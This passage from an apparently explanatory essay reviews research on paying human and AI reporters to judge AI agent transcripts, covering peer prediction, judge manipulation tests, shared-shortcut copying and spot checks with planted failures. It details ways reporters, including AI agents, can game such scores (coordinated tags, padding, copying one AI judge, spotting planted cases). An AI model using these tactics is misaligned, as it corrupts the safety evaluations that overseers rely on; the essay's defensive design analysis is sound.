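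But the theorem applies to methods that use only which reports recur, and a language model also uses the words. Bounded scores also have a simpler advantage. Suppose Ana and Ben each add a six-character tag to their reports, computed from the transcript, with 16 possible values per character. Ana's tag lets the language model predict Ben's, which can raise her log-probability score by up to 6 × ln 16, or about 16.6. That is more than 450 times the average score for an honest verdict in the standing example. Under total variation, the tag can at most cause the critic to link two reports that it wouldn't otherwise have linked.

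Robertson and Koyejo ran experiments on ten tasks in translation, summarisation and peer review. For each task they wrote instructions for about 30 AI agents, some working in good faith and others lazy or deceptive. They measured how often a pair of faithful texts outscored a pair containing one faithful and one bad text. With an uninformative score, this would happen 50% of the time. With the critic, it happened 70% to 77% of the time in translation and summarisation. The critic beat a judge based on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, in nine of the ten tasks, although the judge could also see a reference text. In one task a judge rated an invented conspiracy theory above a summary written by a person.

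They also attacked the scores by altering summaries of Reddit stories without changing their meaning. One attack flipped the case of every fifth letter, and the others added tags, padding or repeated markers. The table includes GPPM, an earlier method that also scores how well one text predicts another.

| | No attack | Flipped letters | Tags | Padding | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (critic) | 77% | 71% | 75% | 76% | 71% |
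| Shannon information | 69% | 62% | 58% | 61% | 55% |
| GPPM | 64% | 56% | 58% | 60% | 61% |
| Judge with reference text | 66% | 60% | 67% | 65% | 54% |

The critic stayed ahead under every attack. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of using a bounded measure, because the Shannon scores came from a different language model, Llama-3.3-70B, as well as a different formula. Measured instead by the gap between the average scores of good and bad agents, GPPM lost the least under attack. Every attack also raised the critic's scores slightly, so attackers would have been paid a little more.

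In peer review the critic scored only 54%, close to chance. Of the ten tasks, peer review is the most like judging a case, since reviewers assess a paper as well as describe it. Robertson and Koyejo didn't test an agent that deliberately packs its text with details from the source. A reporter could do this by copying file names and timestamps from a log without judging anything. With the log-probability score, a network can reduce the benefit of copying by letting the expert read the log before both predictions, as Qiu and colleagues did with the exam question, because details the expert has already seen earn little. But agents' logs can be very long, and the smallest experts can read only short texts.

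### Agreeing with human ratings and resisting manipulation

Developers usually validate an automatic score by checking that it agrees with human ratings. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores also remain reliable when writers try to game them. They altered texts from seven collections of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Some changes removed information, for example by deleting every other sentence or reversing the verdict, and should have lowered the score. Others only added filler, smoothed the wording or made claims more extreme, and should not have raised it.

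The scores they compared included GEM, a 2025 method that uses the same difference of log-probabilities as Qiu and colleagues. They also introduced a new score, which breaks a peer's report into separate statements, has a language model decide whether the candidate's report supports each one, and subtracts the support for statements from a report on another task. Generic remarks support both sets of statements, so they add nothing to the score.

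| | Correlation with human ratings | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Losses of information that went unpunished (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges (four models) | 0.21 to 0.63 | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 7 | 5 |
| Critic reading whole reports | 0.04 to 0.29 | 0 | 15 |
| Critic reading statements | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0 | 3 |

The judges agreed best with people but were by far the easiest to fool. Of the 30 manipulations, 20 fooled Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge and none fooled it as a critic, so the underlying model wasn't the problem. Judges also rewarded superficial work. Xu and colleagues had a model write answers from limited context, such as the question alone for medical questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated these answers more than a standard deviation higher than the originals. The scores based on mutual information sometimes failed to penalise such answers,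 but never significantly rewarded them.

All seven of GEM's failures were in peer review, and five involved reviews from a single machine-learning conference. Reviewers there could have raised their scores by hedging their claims or by exaggerating them. GEM's developers had earlier found that rephrasing a review didn't raise its score, but Xu and colleagues found that scores rose when a language model also reorganised the review. The gain was small, at 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge. GEM also depends on removing differences of style first, because a shared way of writing helps one text predict another. Reporters who let the same model write their reports would also benefit from their shared style.

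The critic that reads whole reports passed every test for inflation, but so would any score that barely reacts to changes in the text, and this critic missed 15 of the 37 losses of information. In two of the peer-review collections, reversing a review's verdict didn't significantly lower its score. That makes sense, since a review is just as recognisably about the same paper whether it recommends rejection or acceptance. But it would be a serious fault in an evaluation network. Two reporters could describe the same log in detail, one calling it safe and the other a failure, and the critic would link their reports, so the network would pay both. The version that reads statements did penalise reversed verdicts. A network could also collect the verdict separately and score it with one of the rules for comparing verdicts across cases.

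The choice of formula matters as much as the choice of measure. When Xu and colleagues used a different formula to estimate total variation from the same statements, the correlation with human ratings on one collection fell from 0.47 to −0.40. The theory guarantees only that *true* mutual information can't rise when someone distorts a report. If the estimate is never off by more than *ε*, a manipulator can gain at most 2*ε* on average, but nobody knows how large *ε* is for text unlike anything the model has been tested on. Xu and colleagues also tested only manipulations fixed in advance. A paid reporter could keep submitting variations and use whichever earned the most, and they leave tests against such a reporter to future work.

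## Experiments with human participants

A proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't show that people will choose it. Miller and colleagues expected most would. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Trick or Treat* with 1,988 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs.

### Learning to give the same answer

The workers played a game with a Halloween story. A few children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. In one type, 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, and in the other, 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one random sweet and then tells a clown which kind it was, truthfully or not. The clown pays each child based on what all the children claim. In the terms used here, the sweet is the signal and the claim is the report.

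Players stayed with the same two or three others for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't chat, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. On top of $1 for taking part, they received their average reward per round. In the first version, this depended on the claim of one randomly chosen peer:

| | Peer claims M&M's | Peer claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Player claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
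| Player claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Honesty is an equilibrium here and pays an average of 91 cents, but players get $1.50 if they all claim M&M's every time. The share of games in which everyone did this rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. At most 5% of games ended with everyone honest.

In the second version, any match paid $1.50, so neither claim paid more than the other. Even so, 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears. Some players said afterwards that they had settled on gummy bears because they were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets.

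Gao and colleagues then tried to block these equilibria by using groups of four and making each player's pay depend on all three of the others. In one version, unanimous claims were no longer an equilibrium. Few groups found the lopsided equilibria that remained, but more than half of the players claimed sweets almost at random, and no game ended in honesty. In another version, unanimous claims paid only 15 cents, compared with 50 cents for honesty. Fewer than 2% of games ended in unanimity, but again none ended in honesty. This is bad news for attempts to fix peer prediction by making honesty the best-paid equilibrium. (Honesty still wasn't the best a group could do. If three players claimed M&M's and the fourth claimed gummy bears, they averaged $1.15, although the fourth got only 10 cents.)

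For comparison, 411 people played alone for a fixed 90 cents per round. Two-thirds of them were honest in every round.

The experiment shows that peer prediction can lead people to lie when they would otherwise have told the truth, but not that a flat fee would work for an evaluation network. The sweet appeared on the screen, so telling the truth took no effort, whereas a reporter on a flat fee can save an hour by not reading a log. The players on fixed pay also had nothing to gain from lying and no peers to imitate, so the payment rule wasn't the only difference between the groups. Playing twenty rounds with the same peers made coordination easy, and Gao and colleagues suggest reshuffling the groups after every round in future experiments. They didn't test rules that subtract agreement across different cases, under which someone who always gives the same answer earns nothing.

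### Telling people that honesty pays

Experiments with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, have had better results. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) asked people which names and terms on a list they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise those was careless or dishonest.

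In the first experiment, 133 people judged 72 items. Some had a chance of $25 if their serum scores were in the top third, while for the others a lottery decided who got the $25. Half of each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know. The second experiment, with 117 students, paid for each item separately and raised the bonus for claiming to know it to 25 cents. These are the shares of invented items that people said they recognised:

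| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No serum | 20% | 24% |
| No serum, bonus for claiming | 42% | 55% |
| Serum | 14% | 13% |
| Serum, bonus for claiming | 14% | 16% |

The serum almost cancelled the effect of the bonus. It also worked better than a signed oath to tell the truth. Among 70 people offered a bonus for claiming to recognise items, those under oath said they recognised 52% of the invented ones, compared with 21% for those paid using the serum.

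In the last experiment, 114 people voted on whether each participant should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency that funds arts projects. When the vote was hypothetical, 76% were in favour, compared with only 44% when it decided what happened to real money. In a hypothetical vote with payment by the serum, 47% were in favour, close to the real vote. However, each group had only about 28 people, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 26 percentage points.

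The main objection to these results is that the researchers never explained the payment rule to participants. They told them that an MIT professor had invented a scoring method, that the journal *Science* had published it, and that people who told the truth would score higher. Lehmann calls this the *intimidation method* and points out that it would work just as well if nobody calculated any scores. The experiments therefore mostly test the effect of telling people that honesty scores higher, rather than the effect of the payment rule itself.

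Two details in Weaver and Prelec's data support this objection. In the donation experiment, votes in favour scored +0.35 and votes against scored −0.10. The people who resisted the temptation to look generous therefore scored worse, but each voted only once, so they couldn't have learned this from experience. The reassurance moved the votes towards the real result even though the other answer scored higher. The reassurance can also be false, because the formula can reward exaggeration once enough people exaggerate. When Weaver and Prelec applied the formula to people in the first experiment who had only the 10-cent bonus, claiming to know an invented item scored +0.23 on average, and admitting ignorance scored +0.08.

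Frank, Cebrian and colleagues used much larger samples in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017). They asked 3,854 people to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. People reported 43% tails without the serum and 47% with it. If people lied only by reporting tails as heads, they misreported about 14% of their tails without the serum and 6% with it.

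The serum's theory can't explain this improvement, because one person's coin flips carry no information about anyone else's. If everyone else reported honestly, heads and tails would both score zero, and reporting heads would still earn an extra cent. The improvement more likely came from the announcement that an algorithm was measuring honesty. In a second experiment, 3,007 people rolled dice and earned more for high numbers. The announcement again made reports more honest, and also showing people the current score for each answer made no significant difference. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of an honesty-measuring algorithm may account for the effect when people can't see the scores. They kept the formula secret in case participants could exploit it.

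Other studies also suggest that such announcements can work, though not reliably. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 ways to motivate online workers, including payments for agreement, penalties for disagreement and a personal appeal with a photo. According to Lehmann, workers who heard about the serum rated content more accurately than those paid by a proper scoring rule. Lehmann also reviews a donation experiment by Barrage and Lee (2010), in which 81% voted to give when the vote was hypothetical, 66% with the serum and 40% when the money was real. The serum therefore removed less than half of the bias. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) asked about health, well-being and language knowledge, and found no difference between the serum and a flat fee. When the researchers selected an answer in advance, people paid by the serum were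 slightly less likely to leave it unchanged than people paid a flat fee.

Only one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments left out the reassurance that honesty paid. They told 27 people that their pay would depend on their own and earlier participants' responses, then showed them the payment after each item. At first these people claimed to know many invented items, but over the 60 items they learned not to. In the last quarter they claimed to know fewer invented items than the flat-fee group from the earlier experiment. So people can learn from the payments alone. But the payments came from a fixed list, based on the answers of earlier participants who had been told that honesty paid. The new participants' answers couldn't change the payments, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would stay honest if everyone were adjusting to everyone else.

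### Predicting other forecasters

Forecasting allows a clearer test because researchers can eventually check the answers. Karger and colleagues (2021), whose study Lehmann describes, gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. One group received a flat fee, another earned more for accurate forecasts, and a third earned more for matching the forecasts of a separate team of *superforecasters*, people whose past forecasts were exceptionally accurate. Karger and colleagues call the third method *reciprocal scoring*.

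Paying people to match the superforecasters made them significantly more accurate than a flat fee did, and almost as accurate as paying for accuracy. They spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources as the people paid for accuracy. But in reciprocal scoring as originally proposed, two similar groups predict each other. Here the superforecasters were paid for being right, and participants probably assumed they were right. The experiment therefore shows that people will work to match a trusted panel, but not whether they will work to match each other. Karger and colleagues also had two teams of experienced forecasters predict each other's estimates of how policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The two teams gave similar answers, but nobody could check whether those answers were correct.

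Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, tested Correlated Agreement, one of the rules that subtract agreement across different questions. For a week, 891 Mechanical Turk workers forecast the answers to 18 questions about sports, politics, the economy and entertainment. They fell into four groups:

- payment for accuracy once the outcomes were known
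- daily payment by Correlated Agreement
- a mixture of the two
- payment for accuracy, with a daily message about how the worker ranked under Correlated Agreement.

Workers who received daily peer-based payments returned more often and updated their forecasts more than those paid only for accuracy, but their forecasts were no better. The average final score was 0.720 with Correlated Agreement alone and 0.725 with payment for accuracy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On easy questions, daily payments made the combined forecast less accurate under some methods of combining answers. Mandal and colleagues suspect that the payments encouraged workers to revise forecasts that needed few revisions.

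As Lehmann points out, these workers had little insight to share. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.75, more than the average worker in any group. The study also didn't pay any group a flat fee, so it can't show whether Correlated Agreement is better than paying for participation alone. But it does show that a network shouldn't treat frequent activity as a sign of careful judgement.

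### A bet that people can understand

In *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) designed a payment rule simple enough to explain in full to participants. The network first announces what share of people it expects to answer "yes". Anyone who answers "yes" earns the actual share minus the announced share, multiplied by a fixed stake. Anyone who answers "no" earns the negative of that amount.

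In the running example, a network would announce a share of 8.75% for "failure". Reporters would have the same incentives as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but here the network has to know the usual rate of flags in advance.

Baillon and colleagues tested whether the bet motivates people to put effort into getting information. In each of ten tasks, 210 students saw two boxes of yellow and blue balls and had to guess which one a virtual coin flip had selected. Before guessing, they could draw a ball from the selected box, but only after counting the zeros in a grid of digits. One group received a flat £3.25. Another gained 20p for each correct guess and lost 20p for each wrong one. The third bet on the other participants' guesses, with similar amounts at stake. If 60% of people were expected to guess the left box and 82% did, those who guessed it earned 22p.

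People in the betting group did the counting task 14 to 16 percentage points more often than people paid a flat fee. Paying for correct answers raised the rate by 23 points, so the bet achieved about two-thirds of that effect without using the correct answer. The bet increased effort but had little room to increase honesty, because once people had drawn a ball, they mostly picked the box it pointed to, however they were paid.

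The second study tested honesty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 692 students in the UK answered questions about risky situations in the past week, such as sharing a lift. Some received a flat fee, and others bet on whether more or fewer people would answer "true" than in the previous week. When a question asked whether something had happened at least once, people who bet were about 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to say "true" than people on a flat fee. Showing the previous week's figures to people on a flat fee had no such effect. Betting made no difference when the question asked whether something had happened at least twice. Baillon and colleagues suggest that people find repeated lapses more embarrassing to admit.

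More admissions don't necessarily mean more truthful answers, though. Under this rule, anyone who expects the share of "true" answers to rise earns more by saying "true", whatever they did. The researchers had no record of people's behaviour to compare the answers with. Results for similar rules are mixed. Lehmann reports that, in another experiment, a closely related betting rule did not make answers more truthful than a flat fee did. A different peer-based rule slightly improved students' grading of each other's work in a real class.

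### How an open network compares

The clearest failure was in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where people played repeatedly, saw how claims affected pay, and could respond to one another. Participants in the more successful experiments had less opportunity to do this. Karger and colleagues paid people for matching a separate panel, Weaver and Prelec's 27 unguided participants faced fixed payments, and nobody in the second betting study took part in more than one week.

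An open network would keep running, so its reporters could learn from thousands of payments. The network could make it harder for them to settle on a private pattern by assigning them new peers for every case, but they might not need one. Gao and colleagues' players coordinated on gummy bears without talking, and "safe" is a much more obvious answer to settle on when failures are rare.

Publishing the payment rule would weaken the reassurance behind most of the serum's successes. Frank and colleagues could hide their formula, but reporters in an open network could calculate which answers pay best, and an AI agent could do this before every verdict. If the network had promised that honesty always pays, reporters would find out when that was false. The first betting study is more encouraging, because the researchers explained exactly how the bets paid and still got more effort from participants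 than with a flat fee.

Reporters in an open network would also be able to talk to each other, and no one could prevent it. Gao and colleagues watched the forums where Mechanical Turk workers meet, to stop them from discussing the game. Mandal and colleagues doubted that they could run a study lasting several months on the site, because the workers talk to each other.

Most of these experiments paid real money, so that doesn't explain why some succeeded and others failed. But the sums were small. In Gao and colleagues' game, a participant who found a better strategy could earn perhaps 60 cents more, once. A reporter who judges cases for a living, or who runs many AI agents, could profit from a better strategy on every case and would have good reason to look for one.

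## Effort, shared shortcuts and spot checks

The simplest way for a reporter to earn more per hour is to stop reading the cases. The network sees only the verdict, so it can't tell an hour spent on a log from a coin flip. A reporter who cares only about money will read a case if

expected pay after reading − expected pay without reading ≥ cost of reading.

This is the *effort condition*. A flat fee fails it because it pays the same with or without the extra effort. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) models this for two reviewers who judge the same item. Under flat pay, a reviewer makes the extra effort only if it costs them nothing. A prize for the better review motivates any reviewer whose cost of extra effort is less than the prize multiplied by how much that effort raises their chance of winning.

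Correlated Agreement rewards agreement on a shared case and subtracts agreement on unrelated ones. In the running example, a careful reporter with careful peers scores an average of 0.0534 per case, and a reporter who guesses averages zero. If reading a case costs $5 in time or computing, each unit of score must be worth at least 5/0.0534, or about $94, to cover that cost.

At that scale, a reporter can gain or lose $94 on a single case. After 100 cases, the reporter has spent $500 on reading and earned $500 on average, with a standard deviation of about $450, and has a 13% chance of owing the network money. If the network can't collect from reporters, it has to add $94 to every payment, which means paying an average of $99 for $5 of work.

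The $94 rate is also based on a choice between careful reading and no reading. Suppose a reporter can instead skim a case for $1 and catch half of the failures rather than 80%, with the same false-alarm rate. At $94 per unit, skimming earns $3, a profit of $2, while careful reading only breaks even. Careful reading becomes more profitable than skimming above about $187. If a careful reporter's peers read only half of their cases and guess the rest, the careful reporter's score halves, and it again takes about $187 per unit to cover the $5 cost of reading. So once some reporters stop reading, the others have less reason to continue.

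A network may not know how much effort reading takes. In the model of *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016), the effort varies between workers and between tasks, and the network uses the answers it receives to learn how much pay to offer.

### Paying by rank

Tournaments can get the same effort from reporters for much less money. *High-Effort Crowds*, by Zhang and Schoenebeck, suggests ranking reporters by score and paying a fixed amount for each rank, so no reporter ever owes money.

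Suppose two careful reporters each judge 100 cases, and the one with the higher score takes a prize. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a reporter who doesn't read the cases does best by flagging half of them at random. This makes the score as variable as possible but wins only about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for careful work. A prize of $2,200 is therefore enough to justify $500 of reading, and the network pays an average of $11 per case instead of $99.

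How well this works depends on the *sensitivity* of the score, which is how fast the average score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues simulated 50 reporters and 500 cases, with each reporter earning a fixed bonus for scoring above a threshold that about a quarter of them reached. Enforced Agreement, which fixes the number of "failure" verdicts each reporter gives, needed the least money to produce a given level of effort. Compared with payments proportional to the score, the bonuses saved more money when the target level of effort was higher.

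Prizes can also tempt reporters to lie. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spot Check Equivalence* that a reporter might misreport to make their score more variable and so improve their chance of coming first. Zhang and Schoenebeck prevent this by adding random noise to the scores, but the noise may also weaken the incentive to work.

### Copying the same AI judge

These calculations assume that reporters who don't read the case will guess independently. They are more likely to paste it into an AI judge and copy its verdict. If all reporters use the same judge, and it gives everyone the same answer, their verdicts will always match.

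Suppose the judge flags 8.75% of cases, as careful reporters do, and two reporters both copy its verdicts. They always agree on the same case and agree on unrelated cases 84.0% of the time, so each earns 1 − 0.840 = 0.160 per case, three times the honest 0.053. At $94 per unit, copying pays $15 for a few seconds of work, while honest reading pays $5 and costs $5. Copying would pay the same if the judge simply flagged the longest 8.75% of transcripts, because the payment doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy.

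The network would also become too confident in its verdicts. When two careful reporters flag a case, it is a real failure 93% of the time. If both reporters instead copy the judge's flag, the second flag adds no information, and the case is a real failure only 45.7% of the time, even if the judge is as accurate as a careful reporter.

Copying the judge could spread from a small start. Suppose the judge catches half of the failures, still flags 8.75% of cases overall, and errs independently of careful reporters. A single copier among honest peers scores 0.031, less than a careful reporter's 0.053, but copying takes almost no effort. Once about 15% of a reporter's peers are copying, copying earns the higher score even before counting the $5, so paying more per unit of score no longer helps.

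Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that this problem affects many payment rules. They consider students who grade each other's essays. A student can look at an essay's length, formatting or grammar without following the argument, and other students will notice the same things.

Their proof covers any rule that bases payment only on reports and doesn't require knowing in advance how reporters' signals are related. Reporters might have two signals about each case, one from careful reading and one from a glance, with the same statistical pattern. The network has only the reports, which look the same whichever signal they are based on, so it has to pay the same for both. If reading costs $5, everyone is $5 better off glancing. The advantage of glancing is larger if glances agree more closely than careful readings do, as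 when reporters share an AI judge.

This doesn't contradict Dasgupta and Ghosh, who proved that no equilibrium pays more than honest work under their rule. Like most work in this field, their proof assumes that each reporter has only one signal about each case. To tell careful reading from a shortcut, the network needs information from outside the reports. It could get the shortcut's answer itself or find out the truth about some of the cases.

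### Paying only for what the model didn't supply

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach. The network asks a language model to judge the cases and groups them by the model's answer. It then applies Correlated Agreement within each group, so the unrelated case used for the penalty is always one on which the model gave the same answer.

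In the running example, the network would separate the cases the AI judge flagged from those it passed. Reporters who copy the judge say "failure" about every flagged case. They agree as often on unrelated flagged cases as on shared ones, so they earn nothing. With the judge that catches half of the failures, careful reporters still average 0.047. This is slightly less than before because the network no longer pays them for information it could have got from the judge, so covering a $5 reading now takes about $105 per unit.

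This works perfectly only if the network has the exact answers that the reporters copied. Language models don't always answer the same way twice, so two copiers may share answers that the network's own run didn't produce. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested how much this matters on two sets of human judgments. In one, online workers had labelled 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, ordinary workers and experts had chosen which they preferred in 10,461 pairs of AI-written answers. The researchers had five language models each answer every question three times, to stand in for two copiers and the network.

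Two runs of the same model shared information that a third run did not capture. But when the network used the same model as the copiers, people usually shared more information with each other than the copies did. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference questions. After allowing for the network's own run, two GPT-4 copies scored 0.256 on the measure of shared information, compared with 0.225 for two people, so if everyone had copied GPT-4 on those questions, they would have outscored honest workers.

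Next, the researchers replaced some real workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied a language model's answers, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the most common answer nearly every time. The table shows how often a real worker outscored a cheater. The error-rate model is a standard statistical method that estimates the right answers and each worker's error rates together.

| Questions and copied model | Simple agreement | Correlated Agreement | Error-rate model | New method |
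|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, GPT-4 | 65% | 70% | 68% | 85% |
| Toxicity, GPT-4 | 60% | 89% | 85% | 91% |
| Toxicity, Mistral | 65% | 75% | 70% | 84% |
| Preferences, Phi | 85% | 82% | 97% | 93% |

The new method wasn't always the best, but it avoided the worst results. On the preference questions with GPT-4 copiers, it still reached 77% in the bottom tenth of its trials, while Correlated Agreement fell to 43%, which is worse than chance. In all but one combination of dataset and model, the network could beat ordinary Correlated Agreement by running the model on only half of the questions.

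These tests counted every original worker as honest, although some may already have been cheating, so the true performance could differ somewhat. Copiers made up at most a fifth of the crowd in these tests, but they could be the majority in an open network.

Another limit is that the network may not know which model reporters are using. Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest scoring each reporter against several models and keeping the lowest score, but a reporter could use a model the network can't access. Reporters can also combine a model's answer with their own, for example by flagging a case whenever either of them sees a problem. The researchers construct an example in which two reporters who do this outscore honest ones, because the network's model doesn't capture everything the reporters' two models share. They write that a network might need to check many answers against the truth to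 catch such mixtures.

Finally, the method treats human judgment as the standard. If the AI judge is better than the reporters, any agreement among them that its answer doesn't explain may come mostly from shared mistakes, and the network would be paying for those. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's models are much more capable. If the network also accepts AI reporters, an agent built on the network's own model would earn almost nothing, even when it was right. That may be reasonable pay for an opinion the network already has, but it would make reporting unprofitable for many honest agents.

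### Checking some of the answers

The second approach is the *spot check*, in which a trusted expert judges a small sample of cases and the network pays reporters according to the expert's verdicts. Reporters don't know which cases will be checked, so they have a reason to read all of them.

The obvious version fails when failures are rare. Suppose the network checks a random sample and pays for each correct verdict. A careful reporter is right about 80% of the failures and 95% of the safe cases, which comes to

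0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 94.25%

overall. A reporter who always says "safe" is right 95% of the time and doesn't have to read anything. Even a reporter who has read the case and seen a problem does better to say "safe", because only 45.7% of flagged cases are failures.

One repair, used by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, is to subtract from a report's score its agreement with the expert's verdict on an unrelated case. Always saying "safe" then earns zero, and careful work earns 0.071 units per checked case. But if the network checks 10% of cases, it must pay about $700 per unit to cover $5 of reading per case.

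It is cheaper to change the sample. If half of the checked cases are failures that the network has planted, and the other half are known to be safe, careful work is right

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 87.5%

of the time, while always saying "safe" is right only 50% of the time. The difference is 37.5 percentage points. At a 10% check rate, the reward for each correct checked answer must satisfy

0.10 × 0.375 × reward ≥ $5,

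which gives about $133. A careful reporter then averages $11.67 per case and never owes the network anything. Honesty also pays after reading, since 94% of the checked cases that a careful reporter flags are real failures.

Planted cases also help peer-based rules by making failures more common. In a queue of 1,000 cases, including 50 planted failures and 50 known safe cases, about 95 are failures instead of 50. This raises honest reporters' average score under Correlated Agreement from 0.053 to 0.097, so the payment per unit of score can be smaller.

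A $133 reward is enough to deter guessing, but not copying the AI judge. The judge that catches half of the failures is right in about 72% of the checked cases. To make a $5 reading worth more than copying the judge, the network has to pay about $317 per correct answer. If the judge were as accurate as a careful reporter, no reward would be enough. In that case, as Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown point out about such signals, the network wouldn't want reporters to do the extra work anyway.

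The network also needs a source of planted failures. It could replay known incidents or instruct a model to misbehave, but these cases must look like the rest of the queue. An AI agent might recognise a published incident, and a reporter who can spot the planted cases needs to read only those. Planted cases also test only for kinds of failure the network already knows about, so a reporter could do well on them and still miss something new.

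### Whether peer comparison still helps

A network with trusted checks can use them alone or combine them with peer prediction. Either way, it scores the checked cases against the expert's verdicts. If it uses checks alone, it pays a flat amount for each unchecked case, while a hybrid scores those cases against peers' reports. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, for a wide range of peer-based rules, the hybrid needs more checks even though it uses more information. The result holds if reporters share a low-effort signal that pays them better than honest reports when nobody checks.

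In a hybrid, checks have to offset both the cost of reading and the extra that reporters can earn from peer payments by all copying the judge. With the $317 reward, careful work pays $50 more than copying on each checked case. If unchecked cases earn flat pay, checking 10% of cases covers the $5 cost of reading, whatever the other reporters do. If the network instead pays for unchecked cases by Correlated Agreement at $94 per unit, each reporter gets $15 per unchecked case when everyone copies the judge and $5 when everyone is honest. The network then has to check about 25% of cases for honest work by everyone to pay better than copying by everyone.

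Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown used the simpler system to run peer grading in a large class over three years, and report that it worked well. They assume the expert's verdicts may contain errors but aren't biased, and that the size of the payments doesn't matter. The second assumption makes more sense for course grades than for money.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues dispute the conclusion drawn from this result in the paper's original subtitle, "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". They measure a peer-based rule by its *spot-check equivalence*, the share of cases a network would have to check against the truth to motivate reporters equally well. An equivalence of 50% means the rule motivates reporters as well as checking half of all cases would.

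In a simulation, 50 reporters each judged 50 cases. Prizes were awarded by rank, and error rates were estimated from real online workers. When reporters worked at 60% of full effort, Correlated Agreement did as well as checking slightly under 50% of cases, and simple agreement did as well as checking more than 60%. These figures were much lower when reporters made little effort, because their peers' reports were then mostly noise. Kong's rule, which multiplies determinants, did badly because its scores were so noisy.

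Those results depend on favourable conditions. The simulated cases had four answers, each correct in 20% to 32% of them, so simple agreement didn't reward hiding a rare answer. The simulation also assumed that reporters state whatever they see. Most importantly, reporters who made no effort guessed at random and independently of each other, so there was no shared shortcut to copy.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues trace the disagreement to three assumptions by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown. First, the three add up payments case by case instead of using a tournament. Second, they hold the reward for a checked answer fixed, although a network can check fewer cases if it pays more for each. With a reward of $3,170 instead of $317, a 1% check rate would be enough, but pay would vary much more. Third, they assume that reporters who make no effort agree perfectly, which in effect assumes that peer comparison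 is worthless. Xu, Zhang and colleagues still concede that this could be a very strong criticism, because many real settings have signals that take little effort to read. They give the example of people who rate AI answers by how authoritative the answers sound instead of whether they are true.

So the dispute is mostly about whether reporters have a good shared shortcut. In an open network they do, because anyone can use the same few AI models. Most of the network's incentives should therefore come from checks, and it should be wary of any peer-based payment that would reward copying. Comparing reports could still help decide which cases to check. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown chose cases without regard to the reports, but they suggest that using the reports to choose might catch uninformative reporting with fewer checks.

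### Correcting for a peer's mistakes

A peer's verdict can also serve as an imperfect check if the network knows how often the peer is wrong. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) uses this idea to pay people for stating probabilities.

Suppose a reporter states a probability that the case is a failure. Under some proper scoring rule, this would earn *S*₁ if the case were a failure and *S*₀ if it were safe. The network doesn't know which it is, but it does know that the peer flags 80% of failures and 5% of safe cases. It can pay

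- (0.95*S*₁ − 0.20*S*₀)/0.75 if the peer says "failure"
- (0.80*S*₀ − 0.05*S*₁)/0.75 if the peer says "safe".

If the case is a failure, the peer says "failure" 80% of the time and "safe" 20% of the time. The *S*₀ terms cancel, and the average payment is exactly *S*₁. If the case is safe, the average is exactly *S*₀. So on average, reporters earn what they would have earned if the network had scored them against the truth, and they earn the most by stating their real belief.

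If the score is one minus the squared error, a careful reporter averages 0.968 per case, and a reporter who always states 5% averages 0.953. The unrounded difference is 0.0159, so if reading a case costs $5, the payment must be about $315 per unit of score to cover it. Stating probabilities still avoids the trap of plain accuracy, because a reporter who sees a problem can say 46% instead of choosing between "failure" and "safe".

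When the network doesn't know the error rates, Liu, Wang and Chen estimate them from the reports on many cases. The network only needs to know whether more or less than half of the cases are failures to tell an honest crowd from one that reverses every answer, and for safety failures this is usually easy to establish. Honesty then pays best whatever the others do, as long as there are enough cases and reporters and each person treats all cases alike. On 14 sets of real forecasts, their scores reflected people's true accuracy better than those of other peer-based methods.

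But the method assumes that reporters make independent errors given the true answer. Liu, Wang and Chen say that no method without ground truth can work if reporters share side information. If everyone copies one AI judge, their verdicts always match, so the method estimates their error rates as zero. The network then treats the judge's answers as the truth and marks down any honest reporter who disagrees.

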